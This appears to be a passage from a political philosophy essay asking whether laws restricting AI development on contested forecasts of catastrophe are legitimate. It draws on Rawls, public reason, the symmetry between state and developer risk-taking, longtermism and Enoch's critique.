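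Precaution can let anyone stop anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price answers that we should rely on experts to filter out the fanciful cases, and that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. This is fair, but it depends on the estimates that critics dispute. The *Challenger* comparison also leaves out the harm of being wrong in the other direction. NASA could have waited for a warmer day, whereas many people might die because of a 20-year halt to AI. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on this point. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, but criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

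The second and third readings work best together. Legislators should use only claims that meet shared standards, and they should judge how much evidence is enough by the stakes on both sides. Under that rule, the Hugging Face attack and a serious though disputed argument are enough to justify a law that requires safety tests and incident reports, but far from enough to justify a halt lasting decades.

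### Developers and the presumption of liberty

Waiting for experts to agree is not a neutral choice for a government, because developers keep building in the meantime, and they too act on contested beliefs. Gebru and Torres trace the race for AGI to a utopian ideology. Even if that history is wrong, AI executives have described the danger themselves. Scher and colleagues report that Dario Amodei put the odds of AI going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at between 10% and 25%. They also quote Sam Altman, who called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Both men lead companies trying to build more capable AI, so they must think that the benefits are worth the danger or that their rivals would do it worse, and many people reasonably reject both judgements.

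Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". That accusation is central to what we can call the symmetry argument. If the state may not impose rules on citizens because of a contested forecast of danger, it is hard to see why a company may expose them to risk because of a contested forecast of safety.

Some critics think the executives' warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound worth investing in. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the boom in AI investment. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the boom then increased the worry. The symmetry argument doesn't depend on the executives being sincere, because even if we disregard their warnings, they have not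 shown that what they are building is safe.

A better answer from the companies' defenders is that the two cases differ because only the state uses force. Rawls's principle of legitimacy governs political power, and a company that trains a model does not imprison anyone. Many liberals, including Gerald Gaus, hold that people may act as they choose until someone justifies stopping them. Rawls also accepted a general presumption against legal restrictions that lack a sufficient reason. Without such a presumption, nobody could have built a railway until every worried neighbour agreed that it was safe.

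But the presumption is strongest when the people who take a risk also bear it. Someone who stores explosives in his flat endangers his neighbours, so he cannot defend it as a private liberty, even if he is confident that there won't be a fire. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, observe that even libertarians often allow interference with one person when it is necessary to protect another's freedom, including her physical safety. Robert Nozick, the best-known libertarian philosopher, left open whether preventing "catastrophic moral horrors" might override people's rights. A developer whose product might kill strangers cannot claim that the risk is its own business. The state is also already involved, since its police and courts protect the data centre from anyone who wants to switch it off.

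This answer could apply to almost any activity if any risk at all counted. Every driver puts pedestrians in some danger, and we accept it because the risk is small, most people benefit from the roads, and drivers obey rules that limit it. A regulator therefore needs credible evidence that AI poses more than ordinary danger. Developers hold most of that evidence, so it is reasonable to make them test their systems and publish the results. The symmetry argument shows that leaving developers alone is a choice the government has to defend, but not that banning their work is better.

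### When the danger counts against democracy

So far the removal test has worked as a safeguard by removing the premises that could justify extreme measures, but Porter and Gibbons show that the safeguard is incomplete. They use Rawls's own theory, with no utilitarian premise, to argue that existential risk gives us a reason to stop treating democracy as a requirement of justice.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about the world but not their own wealth, religion or generation. He thought they would insist on equal basic liberties, including an equal right to vote. Porter and Gibbons reply that these people would also want earlier generations to have followed principles that kept humanity safe. They point to studies showing that most voters know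 little about politics, that voters have little incentive to think about it rationally, and that elections push politicians towards the short term. They conclude that it is doubtful whether democracy always minimises existential risk, which gives people behind the veil a reason not to require it.

Porter and Gibbons define existential risk in Rawls's terms, as the danger of permanently destroying people's ability to exercise a sense of justice and pursue their own idea of a good life. Their argument also works for a single generation. They cite Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk this century, and say that no generation facing anything close to that would want principles that made the danger harder to reduce. They rely on the risks of nuclear war and pandemics, so doubting the danger from AI isn't enough to reject their conclusion.

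They recommend "political experimentalism", not dictatorship. A society that protects freedom of conscience and Rawls's other liberties could try giving more influence to informed citizens, or choosing legislators by lot. They do not claim to know that any alternative would do better, and they accept that other considerations, such as citizens' self-respect, might outweigh their argument.

Even with these caveats, the central premise is too easy to satisfy. Free speech may not always minimise existential risk either, since a scientist might publish the recipe for a pathogen. If such doubts gave us a significant reason to drop a liberty from the list, no liberty would be secure. Porter and Gibbons note that Rawls ranked political liberty below the other freedoms, but citizens also use the vote to defend those freedoms. People who lose the vote in an experiment may be unable to vote to end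 the experiment. Porter and Gibbons's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent universal oppression, so the search for a safer system could itself add to the risk.

The evidence on how democracies perform is also more favourable than their account suggests. Schmidt and Barrett report that the only systematic attempt they know of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals found that performance correlated strongly with democracy. They add that authoritarian governments have poor environmental records. Porter and Gibbons reply that something other than elections may explain the success of today's democracies, and that nobody has tried most of the alternatives. That is true, but it is a weak reason to give up a system with a good record.

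### Three ways to reconcile longtermism with legitimacy

Schmidt and Barrett, who are sympathetic to longtermism, find it harder to reconcile with legitimacy than with freedom and equality. A government can promote freedom for future people as well as present ones. But legitimacy limits what a government may do now, and a ruler can't excuse illegitimate acts today by promising more legitimacy later. Whether legitimacy comes from consent, fair democratic procedure or public justification, longtermist policies are hard to justify as legitimate wherever citizens don't share longtermist priorities.

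They first consider Shulman and Thornley's approach, which is to justify a policy by its benefits to people alive today. They suggest that efforts to prevent extinction may be justified this way. They also cite a survey by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter in which most lawyers and laypeople thought the law should protect future people much more than it does. But people who want more protection may not accept a particular sacrifice to provide it, so the survey offers weaker support than the appeal to present lives.

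Longtermists could also extend Ross Mittiga's argument about climate change to the far future, claiming that very high stakes make emergency powers legitimate. Schmidt and Barrett doubt that most theorists would agree. Few philosophers think a government can gain legitimacy by doing enough good, even though it can lose legitimacy by doing great wrong. Schmidt and Barrett also warn that a permanent state of emergency could lead to the lasting tyranny that longtermists fear.

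The most radical proposal is that governments must be legitimate to future people as well, because today's decisions affect them and they have no say in those decisions. Ludvig Beckman objects that a government cannot rule people who will be free to repeal its laws. His objection is convincing for ordinary laws but less so for irreversible acts, since no later parliament could repeal a machine takeover. Even if future people have a claim on us, that would not settle how much present citizens must sacrifice to meet it. Of the three proposals, only the appeal to present lives gives a sceptical citizen a reason she already accepts.

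### Critics of public reason

All of this assumes that a law needs reasons its opponents could accept. The philosopher David Enoch rejects that assumption in *Against Public Reason* (2015). If he is right, a law can rest on contested grounds and still be legitimate.

Critics say that a legislator who votes for an AI law is imposing her beliefs on others. He replies that her reason for voting is the danger itself, not the fact that she believes in it. She thinks the law will save lives, and if she learned that it wouldn't, she would have no reason to vote for it. He adds that everyone has to act on the world as they see it, including people who vote against the law because they believe AI is safe.

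Enoch also questions how much public reason helps people who disagree with a law. Its defenders require only that reasonable or suitably idealised citizens could accept the law, not that every actual citizen does. A woman who loses her job under an AI ban may take little comfort in the idea that a more reasonable version of herself would have agreed to it.

Other critics, such as Steven Wall, argue that public reason is self-defeating. It requires laws to rest on reasons that everyone could accept, but thoughtful people disagree about that requirement, so it seems not to meet its own standard. Defenders usually answer that reasonable citizens accept the requirement by definition, or that it applies to laws and not to itself. Critics find both answers too convenient, and philosophers still disagree.

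Disagreement would still matter if we rejected public reason. When well-informed people reject an estimate, a careful legislator has grounds to doubt it, and a law that half the country despises may be impossible to enforce. But these are reasons for caution, and other considerations can outweigh them.

If Enoch is right, critics of an AI law would have to show that longtermism is false or that the risk estimate is too high. It would not be enough to show that the law's supporters are longtermists or that experts dispute the risk. Defenders also could not justify the law just by avoiding every contested premise, because a law based on a careless estimate would be bad even if every citizen believed the estimate.
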